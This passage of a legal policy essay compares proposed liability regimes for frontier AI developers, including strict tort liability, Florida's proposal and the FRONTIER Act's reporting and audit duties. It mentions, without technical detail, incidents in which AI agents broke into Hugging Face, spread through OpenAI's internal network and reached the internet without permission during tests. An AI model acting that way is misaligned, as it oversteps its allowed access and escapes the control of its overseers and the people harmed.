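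The announced terms also include no fault requirement and no defence for careful companies. Without either, the law would repeat the main defect of respondeat superior by convicting careful and careless companies alike. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes Uthmeier asking what executives had intended and how much they knew. Those are the right questions, but he was describing his office's inquiries, not the elements of the new crime.

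### Strict liability in tort

According to Slabe's summary, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes changing civil law to make developers strictly liable for harm caused by frontier AI. Weil argues that developing it belongs in the same class of dangerous activity as keeping wild animals. Under this rule, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face for any damage, and no court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

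This only works if victims sue. Hugging Face did not sue and instead partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The largest harms might also cost more than any developer could pay. Weil has suggested punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a larger harm while they can still afford to.

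Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in tort but would not apply it to the criminal offence, partly because AI has many valuable uses. Transporting nuclear waste, by contrast, has one narrow use, so deterring some of it does society little harm. But this argument also counts against strict liability in tort, because having to pay for every accident can discourage even careful developers.

Slabe's better argument is that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. Slabe would still accept strict liability for regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

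### Safety plans and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress is considering a similar bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares the bill with the California and New York laws. All three cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the heavier duties apply only to large developers.

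| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum civil penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report on each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plan and reports, with a new state office to oversee them | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
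| FRONTIER Act | Similar plan and reports, plus a yearly outside audit | 72 hours | $1 million per violation for each day it continues | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

Under these duties, an organisation can break the law through its own disorganisation. Suppose a developer's plan promises to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. An agent does so, but the test continues because each team thinks another is dealing with it. Nobody has a guilty mind, but the company has not followed its plan, and the state can seek a penalty. The pipeline rule that required PG&E to bring its data together worked in a similar way. The developer's penalty is civil, though, so it pays without being convicted.

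A developer can protect itself by writing a vague plan. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, already advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether their plans and safeguards are adequate.

The bill's test of adequacy is weak because it accepts any safeguards that ensure the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $2 billion would pass, even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve those losses. An ordinary negligence formula would plainly require that safeguard.

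These laws can still run into problems when knowledge is divided among employees. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in its report on a model. An employee who writes the report honestly, without knowing about another team's alarming test result, is in the same position as the pump company's certifying officer.

Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, points out that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm.

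Under the bill, the 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were moving through its internal network. If that was enough, a report was due on 30 June, more than a week before the attack peaked. If it was enough only when combined with what another team had seen in May, a court would have to decide whether a company "learns" facts when different employees know them but no one has connected them.

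The bill would create one serious crime: wilfully violating an order from the Secretary of Commerce that a developer suspend or restrict a model presenting an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone convicted could face ten years in prison. Proving a guilty mind should be easier than in most corporate cases. The order must describe the danger and officials must serve it on the company, so senior managers would find it hard to claim that the facts were scattered among their staff.

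The bill has made slow progress. It went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Other AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

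If the federal bill passed, it would largely displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Florida's proposal would probably survive, since it concerns crimes rather than duties of this kind.

### The proposals on the same facts

The next table shows how each proposal would apply to the Hugging Face break-in and to the pump order placed by three AI agents, assuming that each law was in force and covered the companies involved.

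| Proposal | Hugging Face break-in | Pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offence | OpenAI guilty if the damage passes the threshold and it cannot prove reasonable precautions | Purchasing agent's developer guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions |
| Florida's proposal | Depends on whether software can "participate" in a crime without a human criminal | Not guilty, because nobody committed a crime |
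| Strict liability in tort | OpenAI pays for the damage | Purchasing agent's developer pays, if its agent caused the death |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI must report the loss of control in time | No duty to report |

The pump order falls outside the FRONTIER Act because the bill mainly addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Such a law will not cover most ordinary harm from AI agents, so it cannot replace Slabe's offence or civil liability.

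### What counts as reasonable care

Nobody has settled what reasonable care in frontier AI involves, so Slabe is optimistic in writing that a responsible developer would have little to worry about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relies on evaluation and audit methods that do not yet exist. Under Slabe's offence the company bears the burden of proof, so this uncertainty would count against it.

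But a court can recognise some failures without a complete standard. OpenAI, for example, had software that could have raised the alarm but was not running it on the tests. Safety plans would also help, because a company that ignored its own plan would struggle to show that it had been careful. However, following the plan should not be an automatic defence, because that would give companies even more reason to write weak plans.

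### Reasons not to look

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for incidents involving their own models. Anthropic discovered its models' three intrusions only because it reviewed its old tests after the Hugging Face attack. A law like Florida's, which gives no credit for precautions or candour, would give the next developer a reason not to review its old logs. The 72-hour deadline has a similar weakness, since it starts only when a company learns of an incident.

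Slabe's offence handles this better, because a company with no monitoring and no records would find it very hard to prove its defence. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to a developer's records and staff, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. A lower penalty for companies that report promptly, similar to what Arlen and Kraakman recommend, would strengthen either approach.

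### Small firms and open-weight models

The FRONTIER Act's plan and audit requirements apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's main sponsor, argues that the high spending threshold spares smaller innovators. This answers the complaint about small firms quite well, but a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would not have to publish a plan.

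The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could cause a bigger problem, because developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power as training becomes more efficient. The bill allows officials to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards. After release, the developer cannot monitor the model or withdraw it. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm that strangers cause with the model, at least where a court thought the model had contributed enough to the harm. Florida's proposal could also reach websites that host models, including Hugging Face, depending on how broadly the final text defines distribution.

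Slabe's defence would allow a fairer result, because a jury could consider what the developer did before release. The jury should not demand impossible monitoring, but it could ask whether the developer tested how easily users could remove the safeguards, and whether publishing the weights was reasonable given the results.

### Limits on liability

Some lawmakers want developers to face less liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless.

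There is a reasonable case for protecting developers from lawsuits over a doctor's use of their AI if they publish accurate information about the model, since the doctor can check the AI's advice and already has a duty of care to the patient. But if the doctor was careful and the developer was merely careless, the patient could be left with nobody to sue. It would be better to make the protection depend on whether the developer took proper precautions, since a developer can publish accurate information about a model and still design it badly.

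The FRONTIER Act does not exempt developers from liability for harm, but it would protect the licensed assessors. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the job, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But an assessor hired by the developer and almost immune from lawsuits has little reason to be strict. The government could revoke the licence of an assessor that approved inadequate safeguards, but by then the harm might already have happened.
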